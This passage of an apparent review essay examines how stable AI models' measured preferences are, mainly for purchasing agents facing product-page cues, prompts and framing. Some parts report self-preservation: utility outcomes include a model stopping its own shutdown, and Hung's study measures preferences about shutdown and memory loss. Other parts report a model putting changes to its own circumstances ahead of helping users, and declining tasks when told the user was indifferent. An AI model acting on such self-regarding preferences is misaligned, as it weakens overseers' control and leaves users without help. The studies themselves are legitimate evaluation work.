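For the utility experiment, Trhlik and colleagues chose 50 outcomes in six domains: human life, money, animals, world events, AI systems gaining power or resources, and the model's own fate, such as stopping its shutdown. In each task, each model compared every pair ten times in each order. The researchers fitted Thurstonian utilities separately for each task and fixed the utility of "no change" at zero in every fit, so all the scales share a zero point.

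The ranking of the 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between any two tasks. But because the outcomes range from nuclear war to receiving $1, the correlation can stay high even when many outcomes swap places with others ranked close to them. Across the five models, an average of 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks, and the typical move was two or three places.

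Preferences about world events changed least, and those about animals and human life changed most. Preferences about money matter most to the supplier, because reservation prices are measured in money. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 51% of the tests on money outcomes showed a significant change, compared with 4% for Llama 3.3 70B. The Reddit task in particular changed how much weight Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave to debts.

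The researchers calculated an exchange rate for every pair of outcomes in each of the five tasks by dividing one fitted utility by the other and ignoring the sign. For each pair, they then divided the largest of the five rates by the smallest. The last column of the table gives this ratio for each model's median pair.

| Model | Country comparisons that changed significantly, of 60 | Outcomes that changed rank significantly | Largest exchange rate divided by smallest |
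|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 60% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 | 70% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 60% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 70% | 3.68 |

The average of the last column is 2.47. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model tested, was the most sensitive to the task, and the smallest Llama was the least sensitive, but one leading commercial model is too few to establish a trend. The measured value of a human life differed by a median factor of 1.89 depending on whether Trhlik and colleagues used $1 million or $100 million as the fixed point of comparison.

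The factor of 2.47 compares the highest and lowest rates across five tasks. Between any two tasks, the typical factor was 1.55, which is more relevant to someone who measures in one task and predicts behaviour in another. Some of this variation is noise, because the largest of five noisy estimates would exceed the smallest even if the true rates were equal. Trhlik and colleagues ran their rewording and temperature controls on the country questions but not on the utilities, so there is no baseline for how much the rates vary within a single task. For noise alone to produce these factors, every rate would need an error of nearly 40%. That seems too large when each utility rests on 980 answers per task, except for outcomes with utilities near zero, where a small error in the denominator greatly changes the ratio. Such outcomes may explain why the factor exceeded 20 for the most volatile tenth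 of pairs in several models.

On the other hand, a ratio of utilities can understate the change in price. Trhlik and colleagues interpret the 1.89 to mean that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double from one task to another. That would follow if utility rose in proportion to money, but Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves that flatten as the amounts grow. In the supplier's overnight fit, raising the coffee machine's utility from 1.2 to 1.5 (a factor of 1.25) raises the reservation price from $600 to about $1,100 (a factor of 1.8).

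### The bare question is also a task

An offline copy that answers bare questions is in the neutral condition, which is not a midpoint of the other conditions. In the utility experiment, only the Reddit task differed more from the rest. On the country questions, all five models favoured the Global North more under the neutral question than they did on average across tasks. The reasoning they wrote under it was formal, closer to a school essay than to a vlog, and contained more hedging than in any other task. Preferences measured with bare questions therefore describe the model in one particular situation, which may be unlike the one in which it makes a live purchase.

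All five models also moved toward the Global South when writing a vlog script. If models share such shifts, a supplier could measure a shift on an open-weight model and use it to correct the map of a model that is harder to query. The evidence that they do is suggestive at best. If each model had moved at random, all five would have moved in the same direction on a given task one time in 16. Across five tasks, this would happen on two or more about 3% of the time, treating the tasks as independent. But the agreement concerns a single measure, the gap between North and South. For the 50 outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues report that comparisons involving Reddit produced 39% larger changes in rank than the others, which describes the size of the changes but not their direction.

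Trhlik and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell whether the task changes what the model favours or what it infers the user wants. A model writing a vlog script might name Brazil because it expects vlog viewers to like Brazil. They argue that their conclusion holds either way, which is right about the instability of the measurements, but the cause affects how far the result extends. If the models were guessing at an audience, a purchasing agent, which serves a client instead, may have preferences that shift for other reasons and by other amounts.

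Every task in the study involved writing in English, and none involved buying anything. Trhlik and colleagues expect that testing more contexts would reveal more instability. That may be true across all uses of a model, but two purchasing prompts probably differ less than a vlog and a news article do, so preferences could shift less between them. Nobody has run the same test with purchasing prompts and prices.

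### Instructions, personas and who is asking

A system prompt usually tells the agent what to value as well as what task to do. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, measured how closely models follow such instructions. They gave GPT-5 (at high and minimal reasoning settings), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients in four medical settings, such as suspected heart disease and infant crying. In separate queries, they asked for the probability that the patient had the condition and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then fitted a logit model to find the relative penalties for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained the decisions.

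Suppose a missed illness is as bad as four false alarms, and deferring is half as bad as one false alarm. If the chance of illness is 30%, the expected loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for diagnosing it, 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so deferring is best. At 60%, the expected losses are 0.4, 2.4 and 0.5, so diagnosing is best.

When Yamin and colleagues stated the costs they wanted in the prompt, the fitted ratios usually moved in the right direction, but many stopped short of the target or overshot it. GPT-5 at its high setting was the most likely to land within 20% of the distance to the target, but its ratios still moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings, compared with 25% for GPT-5 at its minimal setting. A supplier who learned that a client's prompt weighs reliability twice as heavily as price therefore could not simply put a factor of two into the map, and would have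 to run the copy with that sentence in the prompt.

Information that has nothing to do with values had a similar effect. Adding a probability of illness to the prompt made the models more decisive, as if deferring had become more costly, even when the figure was the model's own earlier estimate. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much a correct probability would improve the decisions, assuming that it would change the model's beliefs but not its fitted costs. These predictions correlated at −0.26 with the actual improvements, compared with 0.75 when they used the costs fitted after the probability was added. A note in a client's prompt such as "these machines fail about 5% of the time" might therefore change the agent's trade-offs as well as its beliefs.

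Asking models for their cost ratios was less accurate than estimating the ratios from their choices. The reported costs matched between 24% and 60% of the models' decisions, while the fitted costs matched between 61% and 82%. The fitted figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers tested the costs on the same decisions they used to estimate them. The experiments also put the instructions in the question rather than in a separate system prompt, and they concerned diagnosis rather than purchases.

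System prompts often assign a persona as well. Trhlik and colleagues left personas out because a model told to play someone else can be expected to choose differently. They cite four studies from 2023 to 2026 as evidence that personas reliably shift models' values and behaviour. Those studies covered subjects such as toxic language, simulated survey respondents and personal values, so they are little evidence of how far a persona like "careful procurement officer" would move a reservation price.

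Even a sentence about who is asking can have a large effect. Anthropic tested this in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), the report it published on the model's capabilities and behaviour. The test offered the model a choice between a change to its own circumstances that it had earlier suggested and a case of minor help to a user, such as saving someone several hours of work. When the question was plain, Mythos Preview chose the change to its circumstances 59% of the time. When the question began by saying that it came from Anthropic's model welfare team, the figure was 83%. It was 91% with a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. (One passage of the card gives the last two figures the other way round, but the results for other models support this order.)

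Rewording the question mattered much less. Across 30 versions with different phrasings and option orders, Mythos Preview departed from its majority answer only 8% of the time. The ranking of the models also stayed the same under every framing, with Mythos Preview the most willing to choose the change, then Claude Opus 4.6, then Claude Sonnet 4.6. An auditor could therefore have used any framing to compare the models, but predictions of how often one model makes the choice would have been off by 24 points or more.

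In another test, Anthropic ranked 3,600 tasks by how much Mythos Preview preferred to do them. The ranking stayed fairly stable under most changes of framing, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.89, but the correlation fell to 0.48 when the question was which task seemed most helpful. This matters for the supplier because a purchasing agent's job is to choose what helps the client. Asking "which do you prefer?" may measure preferences that the live agent does not act on when working for a client.

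Eleos AI Research, which assessed the model independently for the same card, found a related effect. Mythos Preview wrote upbeat corporate prose without protest when instructed to, but declined many of these tasks when told that the user didn't care whether they got done. Its stated preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted which ones it chose. These tests covered one developer's models and questions about tasks and welfare, so they don't show that a purchasing agent would change its price by a similar amount if it believed its client was indifferent.

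### What an outsider can infer

An outsider who can't see an agent's system prompt doesn't know facts such as its budget, and questioning a copy can't reveal them. The prompt may also specify the agent's role, its task and who appears to be speaking to it, all of which shift the model's tendencies. An outsider can learn more about those tendencies by writing 20 plausible purchasing prompts and asking a copy the same questions under each one. If the copy accepts a price of $500 under all 20, the real prompt probably won't reverse that choice unless it contains a rule about price.

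Where the answers differ between prompts, the spread shows how much the outsider doesn't know. Asking more questions reduces sampling noise but doesn't reduce this spread. With σ² as the variance between prompts, τ² as the variance of a single answer and n answers collected under one guessed prompt, the expected squared error in predicting the live agent is about

2σ² + τ²/n

The first term contains a 2 because the guessed prompt and the real one each differ from the average. The supplier cannot reduce this term by asking more questions. Averaging over many plausible prompts reduces it, but only towards σ², the variation of the real prompt alone.

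If purchasing prompts shifted prices by the factor of 1.55 that Trhlik and colleagues found between writing tasks, an overnight estimate of $600 could correspond to a live reservation price anywhere from about $390 to $930. The machine costs the supplier $400, so the supplier could not sell it at a profit at the lower end of that range. The supplier could still be confident that the agent prefers a good machine to a bad one at the same price.

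A supplier that subscribes to the same purchasing software as the client can see how the agent behaves under the software provider's standing instructions, but not under any rules the client has added. A supplier that tracks how often the agent accepts each price in live sales may also detect a hidden limit. If acceptances stop abruptly at $500 for one client, a spending limit is the most likely explanation, because a model's own tendencies usually produce a more gradual decline. The supplier would need to see more than a few refusals to tell the two apart.

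A provider can change a system prompt without changing the model, so even accurate knowledge of the prompt can go out of date. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model had regressed in some conversations about suicide and self-harm and needed improvement in parts of child safety. It says that updates to claude.ai's system prompt had largely dealt with these issues. Someone querying the same model without the updated prompt could still have seen the old behaviour. A provider of purchasing software can also revise its instructions at any time without announcing it.

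## How product pages and seller text change purchases

When a purchasing agent opens a product page, the page's text joins the system prompt and the client's request in the model's input. Parties with different interests shape that page. The supplier writes the description, the marketplace chooses the position and badges, and earlier customers supply the ratings. The supplier is better placed here than with the system prompt, because it wrote its own page and can test it overnight on an offline copy of the agent. It still doesn't know which rival pages the agent will read or where the marketplace will place the supplier's page.

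A cue is a sentence or badge on a product page, such as a best-seller claim, that can sway a choice. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have measured how strongly cues, position and price affect agents' choices. These experiments all used synthetic shops where nobody paid for or received anything.

### Position and badges on a page of results

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop whose results page showed eight products in two rows of four. The listings came from Amazon and covered eight categories, from staplers to washing machines. The agent looked at a screenshot of the page and put one product in the cart. The researchers told it that the customer had no particular requirements and that it should use its best judgement.

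For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the product positions, varied the ratings and review counts, multiplied each price by a random factor (mostly between 0.55 and 1.8), and randomly assigned the tags "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only X Remaining". Because the tags were random, any difference in how often the agent chose tagged products is an effect of the tag, not of the product's quality.

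Allouah and colleagues then fitted a conditional logit model for each of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the logarithm of price. The coefficients give the price increase that would cancel the benefit of a better position or a badge. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row added 1.224 to a product's score, and the coefficient on log price was −1.623. A price increase of e^(1.224/1.623) − 1, or about 113%, would therefore cancel the advantage of the top row.

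| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" tag | −8% | −14% | −11% |

The largest figures exceed most of the price changes in the experiment, so they depend on the logit curve holding outside the range of the data. The ranking of effects within each column is more reliable than the percentages.

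The models also favoured different columns. Without position bias, each of eight identical products would be chosen 12.5% of the time. The fitted coefficients imply that GPT-4.1 would choose the top left position about 37% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose that position about 12% of the time and the one to its right about 27%. A supplier who measured position effects on one model would misjudge the best position for the other.

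Position effects persisted when the prompt told the agent not to let position influence it, and when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain ranked list of product data, like the input an agent might receive through a marketplace's programming interface. Telling the agent to ignore position and prioritise price had a much larger effect, multiplying the price coefficient by three to six and reducing the value of the "Overall Pick" badge. The table therefore describes agents whose clients have stated no preferences, and its estimates can be badly wrong once a client adds even one sentence of instruction.

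Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment in late September 2025, about seven weeks after the first runs. The estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 barely changed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weight on the top row nearly doubled, which by the same calculation raises the value of a place there from 17% to about 40%. Updating that model from its preview version to the official release had an even larger effect, turning a slight preference for the bottom row into a clear preference for the top row. One fitness watch lost 25 percentage points of market share after the update, although its listing had not changed.

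### Agents and people facing the same pages

Responding to badges may not be unique to AI agents, since shops use badges because people respond to them. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) included a human comparison. Its software edits each page of a shopping site before the agent reads it. The agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to write out its reasoning, then put one product in the cart.

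The researchers added one of ten sentences below one product's title. Some claimed an expert recommendation, strong sales or limited availability, and others offered free shipping or a second item free. Two were unfavourable, such as a notice that the buyer could not return the product. The researchers tested each of 17 models on 1,500 set-ups, which combined 50 product pairs, ten sentences and three conditions (no sentence, a sentence on the first product, a sentence on the second). Thirty people each made 50 choices from the same set-ups.

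The table shows how much each feature changed the probability of choosing a product, in percentage points, when the two products differed in price and rating as they naturally would. A negative number means the feature made the product less likely to be chosen.

| Feature of the product | People | Lowest of 17 models | Highest of 17 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen first | 4.0 | −35.4 | 88.8 |
| Higher rating | 5.0 | 2.9 | 81.2 |
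| Lower price | 9.4 | −0.9 | 34.3 |
| Added sentence | 9.9 | −4.0 | 37.2 |

Some effects were even larger when the researchers paired products with equal ratings. In those pairs, Llama 4 Maverick chose the cheaper product 93 percentage points more often than the more expensive one. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more biased than people on every dimension they measured, but their figures for added sentences don't support this. Nine of the 17 models, including o3, GPT-5 Mini and both Llama 4 models, responded less to the sentences than people did. The human figures are also imprecise. With 30 participants, only the effect of the added sentence was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the participants never saw the pairs with equal ratings or prices.

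Part of the gap may come from comparing a crowd with an individual. Thirty people have different tastes, so a small price difference changes the minds of only a few, while a single model asked 1,500 times has one set of tastes and may change its answer on nearly every pair at once. A seller who faces thousands of instances of the same agent therefore faces demand that may shift all at once, whatever the comparison shows about bias.

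The same ten sentences also had very different effects depending on how similar the two products were.

| Model | Pairs as they came | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13 | 22 | 53 |
| o3 | 8 | 19 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 | 44 | 56 |

Like position, a cue matters most when the options are otherwise similar. An effect such as "this sentence raises sales by 50 points" therefore depends on the rival product as well as the sentence, and can't be applied to a different rival.

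Instructions about the user's preferences changed the results even more. In a test with six of the models, a line saying that the user doesn't trust expert recommendations nearly eliminated their effect, while a line saying that the user values them highly made the agents follow them almost every time. Cherep and colleagues report that the stated preference largely suppressed the effect of everything else on the page.

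### Putting a price on a sentence

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the effect of cues in money instead of percentage points. A cue's price-equivalent is how much more a product with the cue costs than an otherwise identical product without it when the agent chooses each half the time.

1. Take two products with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, and add a sentence to the description of one.
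2. Ask the model which of the two it would recommend, and tell it to answer only "Left" or "Right".
3. Repeat the question with the sentence on each product and with each product in each position, so that all four layouts appear equally often.
4. Raise the price of the product with the sentence by 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 12%, 18% and 26%, asking the same questions at each price.
5. Find the price at which the share choosing that product falls to one half.

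The price-equivalent is the smallest premium g for which S(g) ≤ 1/2, where S(g) is the share at that premium averaged over the four layouts. The crossing usually falls between two tested prices, so the researchers draw a straight line between the neighbouring points. For example, if the share is 53% at a premium of 12% and 33% at 18%, the line falls 20 points in total and reaches 50% after the first 3. The crossing is therefore 15% of the way from 12% to 18%, at 12.9%.

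For GPT-4o, a sentence calling a pair of headphones a best-seller chosen by over 10,000 customers offset a 12.9% price increase (95% interval 10.9% to 17.1%). The agent would be as likely to recommend the headphones at about $147 with the sentence as at $130 without it. At that $130 price, the interval corresponds to an increase of $14 to $22.

The 12.9% figure pools six pairs of headphones. For the pair that actually cost $129.99, GPT-4o stopped preferring the product with the sentence at a premium of 10.0%, or $13. For a pair of studio headphones at $149.99, it never stopped, and still preferred the product with the sentence when it cost $39 more. A supplier selling one product needs the figure for that product, because the pooled figure could be too high or far too low.

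### What the choice rate at equal prices hides

The full audit consisted of 113,472 trials on seven models in two product categories, headphones and coffee machines. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o from July 2026. The first column of figures is the share of headphone trials in which the model chose the product with the sentence when both products cost the same. Most earlier studies reported this share.

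| Content of the added sentence | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent, headphones | Price-equivalent, coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular choice | 67% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Over 1,000 customers | 70% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Number-one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Recommended by experts | 100% | 19.8% | 21.6% |
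| Only a few left | 95% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Has a printed serial number | 99% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Nine in ten buyers keep it (rival: one in ten returns it) | 72% | 22.3% | Over 26% |

In Buecheler and colleagues' tests on headphones, six conditions won at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or $2 to $28 on a $130 item. Ranking by choice rate would put the note about a serial number level with the expert recommendation, though the recommendation was worth ten times as much. It would also put the claim of limited stock well above the sentence about buyers keeping the product, though that sentence kept its advantage over a price gap fourteen times as large.

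This happens because nothing else separates two identical products. Suppose a sentence adds c to the log-odds of choosing a product and each percentage point of extra price subtracts λ. The log-odds at a premium of g percentage points are c − λg, so the sentence's price-equivalent is c/λ. At equal prices, a sentence with c = 5 wins 99.3% of the time and one with c = 10 wins 99.995% of the time. The 144 answers that Buecheler and colleagues collected at each price would hardly distinguish the two, although the second offsets twice the price premium.

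GPT-4o did not follow this formula exactly. In a fitted logit model, λ was about 1.1 without any cue, 0.3 when one product had the strong best-seller claim, and 0.1 when it had the sentence about buyers keeping the product. Both cues made GPT-4o favour the product more and respond less to price. A map that treats a cue as a fixed bonus would therefore predict the wrong acceptance probabilities away from the crossing.

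The price-equivalent is a ratio, so it can be large because the cue has a strong effect or because price has little effect on the model's choices. Buecheler and colleagues tested the effect of price separately by offering identical products with no cue and raising the price of one by 10%. GPT-4o chose the more expensive product 1% of the time, and Amazon's Nova Micro chose it 44% of the time. Nova Micro also kept choosing products with a best-seller claim when they cost more than twice as much as the alternative, so its price-equivalent has no meaningful value.

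The ratio also explains why the top row in the mock shop was worth so much more than the first place in a list of two. Allouah and colleagues valued the top row at 91% of the price for GPT-4.1, while Buecheler and colleagues valued the first position at 1.0% for GPT-4o. The models and layouts differ, and so does the response to price. When eight listings in the mock shop were identical except that one was 1% cheaper, GPT-4.1 chose the cheaper one 91% of the time. When the products differed in brand and features, a 10% price rise reduced a rarely chosen product's sales by only about 14%. A sentence worth $17 between identical products might therefore be worth considerably more between two different coffee machines, which the client's agent would normally be comparing.

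### How well a price-equivalent carries over

Buecheler and colleagues reworded the question in four ways and measured six of the sentences again on GPT-4o. The four sales claims kept the same order in every wording, but the strong best-seller claim and the sentence about buyers keeping the product swapped places in one. The price-equivalent of the strongest sales claim varied from 16.4% to 24.7%. Results for coffee machines closely followed those for headphones. The researchers conclude that the rankings and rough sizes can be trusted, but not the exact percentages.

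Rewriting the rest of the description had a smaller but noticeable effect. Twelve truthful versions of one product's description, with the same facts and cues, had price-equivalents between 2.3% and 8.0%. In the mock shop, rewriting only the title significantly changed a product's market share in a quarter of the cases that Allouah and colleagues tried.

Position matters more than the pooled figures suggest. For the claim of limited stock, the price-equivalent was 6.1% when the product with the sentence came first and 0.9% when it came second. Averaged over both orders, the share crossed one half at 1.6%, below the 3.5% mean of the two figures. On a $130 item, the sentence would be worth about $8 in first place and $1 in second, compared with a pooled estimate of $2. The price-equivalent of the expert recommendation was 25.7% in first place and 13.1% in second.

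Even the direction of the position effect can change with the set-up. GPT-4o tended to pick the first product in the one-word test. In the experiment by Cherep and colleagues, it read two pages in separate tabs and reasoned before acting, and it favoured the second by 40 points when ratings and prices were equal. The two studies took place about a year apart and may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but a position bias measured by one method would still have predicted the wrong choice under the other.

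The differences between models were larger than any of these. The table gives price-equivalents for headphones.

| Model | Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | Recommended by experts | Nine in ten keep it | Chose the dearer of two identical products at +10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 19.8% | 22.3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.6% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 1% |
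| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% | 4.0% | 9.3% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Jev | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0% |

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best-seller claim had a median price-equivalent of 10.0% across six product pairs, ranging from zero to over 26%. The pooled crossing of 1.8% makes the model look nearly immune to the claim, but a few pairs on which it switched very early pulled that figure down. At equal prices, it chose products with a limited-stock claim 19% of the time, while GPT-4o chose them 95% of the time. A supplier who added that claim after testing its page on GPT-4o would lose sales from agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

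Jev, made by TypeSafe AI, returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Buecheler and colleagues queried it on 30 September 2026 with the same prompts as the other models. They had also tried passing it the same product information as a structured data object instead of plain text. The price-equivalent of the strong best-seller claim for headphones was 2.0% with plain text and 10.8% with the structured object. For coffee machines, it was 1.6% and over 26%. With the same facts, cue and model, changing only the input format changed the price-equivalent at least fivefold. An agent that receives product data through a marketplace's interface and a copy that receives pasted text could differ in the same way, although nobody has reported such a large effect of format for a text-writing model.

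### Information and framing

A buyer who pays more because of a cue isn't necessarily making a mistake. A product that 10,000 people have chosen is less likely to be terrible, and a client might want the agent to pay something for that reassurance. The price-equivalent of a sentence about the product's popularity combines the value of the information with the effect of its wording. Buecheler and colleagues make the same distinction and say that the measure alone doesn't show an irrational bias.

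Some of GPT-4o's responses look like reasonable uses of information. A recommendation by audio experts was worth 19.8% on headphones but 1.9% on a coffee machine, where a recommendation by coffee experts was worth 21.6%. A claim of over 1,000 customers was worth almost nothing, but in the paper's printed example both products already had 4,400 ratings, so the claim added no new information. A claim of 10,000 customers was worth 12.9%, which fits this explanation. However, the seller wrote these claims and the agent could not check them. An agent that believes them gives every seller a reason to make them, whether or not they are true.

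Framing, in the strict sense, changes how information is presented without changing its content. GPT-4o showed no sign of responding differently to a product rating of 4.8 out of 5 than to one of 9.6 out of 10, or to 25% of shoppers having chosen a product than to one in four. But it would accept a 22.3% higher price for headphones when told that nine in ten buyers keep them than when told that one in ten returns them, although the two statements are equivalent. This difference, $29 on a $130 item, clearly violates description invariance, the principle that an agent should value the same thing equally however someone describes it. Llama 3.3 70B showed no preference between the two wordings, so the violation isn't common to all models.

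A seller's wording can be informative, since a shop with few returns has more reason to advertise that. This might explain a small premium, but here both products came with figures that implied the same return rate.

### The same fees written three ways

Framing can also affect purchases by making a price harder to calculate. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) simulated a market with two sellers of subscriptions. Each contract had a monthly charge, a free allowance, a rate for extra usage, a credit for heavy users and a set-up fee. A seller could state these rules directly, reorder the clauses, or restate some of them as annual amounts and amounts per 100 units, which the buyer has to convert. The total payment was the same in all three versions, and the shorter ones were padded with neutral filler to match the word counts.

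The buyer was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. It had information on what each service was worth to the client and could choose to buy nothing. Ning tested four versions of the buyer on the same 48 scenarios, using every combination of prices and presentations with the sellers in both orders.

| Help available to the buyer | Chose the best option |
|---|---|
| Up to 256 tokens of reasoning | 33% |
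| Up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 58% |
| Correct totals supplied, model compares them | 69% |
| Model writes the sums, a calculator works them out and compares | 84% |

The model with the calculator chose different offers under different presentations, whereas a buyer that always calculated the payment correctly would choose the same one. In one comparison, Ning held the rival's offer and the seller's own price fixed and changed only the presentation. The seller's average profit was 17.7 units with the direct version, 28.2 with the reordered clauses and 24.0 with the conversions. The version that required the most arithmetic was not the most profitable. Profit was about 60% higher with the reordered version than with the direct one, but the two also differ in wording, so clause order alone may not explain the rise.

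The calculator could not prevent these errors because the model still had to translate the contract into a sum. In one scenario, two offers had true totals of 166.8 and 288.0 for services worth 288 and 348 to the client, so the first was better, with a surplus of 121.2 against 60. The model left charges out of both sums and got totals of 129 and 162. The calculator then correctly found that the resulting surplus was larger for the second offer, at 186 against 159.

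Here, the presentation changed what the agent believed it would pay. In GPT-4o's response to the sentence about buyers keeping a product, by contrast, the agent knew both prices and put a different value on the same fact. An auditor can tell the two effects apart by supplying the correct total, which should remove an arithmetic error but not a preference for a particular wording.

Ning's comparison of profits covers one small model and a single rival offer, chosen after the data were in, and each prompt received only one answer per order. The study's main result is that the ranking of two buyers reversed once sellers could adapt their offers. Averaged over all the offers in the grid, the buyer with the calculator served its client better than the buyer with correct totals. Ning then calculated which offers would be stable if each seller chose the price and presentation that earned it the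 most against a given buyer. Under those offers, client surplus was 53 units for the buyer with correct totals and 33 for the one with the calculator, because the sellers facing the calculator could charge more. Resampling the scenarios and repeating the whole calculation gave differences from −13 to 34 units, so the reversal is uncertain. But a preference map fitted to offers that a researcher chose may still describe a live agent poorly once sellers have adapted their offers to it.

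## How much of a measured preference belongs to the model

Each experiment so far changed a few conditions, such as the option order, the task or a sentence on a product page. To judge a whole preference map, an auditor also needs to know how large the effects of such changes are compared with real differences between models. Generalisability theory provides a way to compare them. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced it in 1963 to study the reliability of tests.

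Suppose ten students write an essay on each of two topics, and three teachers mark every essay. The marks depend partly on the students' ability, but also on how strict each teacher is, how hard each topic is, and combinations such as a teacher disliking one student's style. Because every teacher marks every essay (a crossed design), an analyst can estimate how much of the spread in marks comes from each source. If most of the spread comes from the students, three other teachers would probably rank them similarly.

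In a preference map, models correspond to students, outcomes to topics, and instruments to teachers. An instrument is the question format used to elicit a preference, such as a forced choice between two outcomes.

### One set of outcomes, five instruments

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied the theory in August 2026. Earlier studies of what models prefer had disagreed, but they differed in models, outcomes and instruments all at once, so nobody could tell which difference was responsible. Hung kept the models and outcomes fixed and varied the instrument. The 15 outcomes concerned the model's own situation, such as shutdown, repetitive work or losing its memory between conversations. There were five instruments:

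- a forced choice between two outcomes, worded as in *Utility Engineering*;
- a request that the model predict its own answer to such a choice;
- a game in which the model collects points but one option also carries a cost, described by a number, which rises until the model stops taking the points;
- the same game with the cost described in words;
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth how much of another.

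Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Llama 3.1 70B, went through every combination five times. The 11,400 scored answers combine into one score for each model, instrument, outcome and repeat. Because the instruments use different scales, Hung standardised each model's scores within each instrument. This removes differences in overall level between models or instruments and leaves only the pattern across outcomes.

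The calculation requires a score in every cell, and three models (Claude, Llama and Hermes 3) were missing some scores. The results therefore cover only the other five: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Source of variation | Meaning | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | All models rate some outcomes higher, whatever the instrument | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
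| Model and outcome | One model rates an outcome higher than other models do, whatever the instrument | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Instrument and outcome | An instrument raises an outcome for every model | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model, instrument and outcome | An instrument raises an outcome for one model but not for others | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Repeats | The same model answers the same question differently | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

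Only two rows describe lasting differences between models. The "model and outcome" row covers differences that stay the same across instruments, and the "model, instrument and outcome" row covers those that change with the instrument. The second row makes up 0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279), or 87.6%, of their sum, so most of the lasting difference between models' preferences depends on how the researcher asked.

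Limited data would produce some apparent dependence even if the instruments were interchangeable. Hung therefore simulated 200 studies of the same size in which all five instruments measured the same fixed set of preferences for each model. The share averaged 27.8% in these simulations, with a 95th percentile of 36.5% and a maximum of 44.2%.

### What more repeats can and cannot fix

The generalisability coefficient, G, is the proportion of the measured differences between models' preferences that a fresh set of instruments and repeats would reproduce. With n_i instruments and n_r repeats,

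G = s²(mo) / [s²(mo) + s²(mio)/n_i + s²(res)/(n_i·n_r)]

where s²(mo) is the variance for model and outcome, s²(mio) the variance for model, instrument and outcome, and s²(res) the variance between repeats. For five instruments and five repeats, the denominator is 0.0279 + 0.0393 + 0.0131 = 0.0803, so G is 0.35. With one instrument and one repeat, it is 0.0279 / 0.5521, or 0.05. Researchers conventionally ask for 0.80 before they use a measurement to decide an individual case. At five repeats, that would take about 38 instruments.

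The last column of the table follows from the formula when the number of repeats grows without limit.

| Instruments | 1 repeat | 5 repeats | 10 repeats | Unlimited repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 40 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Extra repeats reduce only the noise term, while extra instruments reduce both error terms. Ten instruments scored once do as well as five instruments scored five times, with 10 scores instead of 25. An auditor who doubts a map should therefore add question formats before repeats.

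### How far to trust the 87.6%

Hung wrote the paper alone during a research sprint, and ran all the questions in one language, through one gateway, in under two hours. The deployment context was also fixed, although Trhlik and colleagues found that the task alone changes exchange rates. The result did not depend on any one model or instrument. Removing each in turn, or removing four outcomes that one instrument could not grade properly, left the share between 77.7% and 93.4%. Removing Gemini was an important check because it gave an answer of exactly zero on 96% of the exchange-rate questions, and standardising nearly constant scores turns a few stray answers into an apparent preference.

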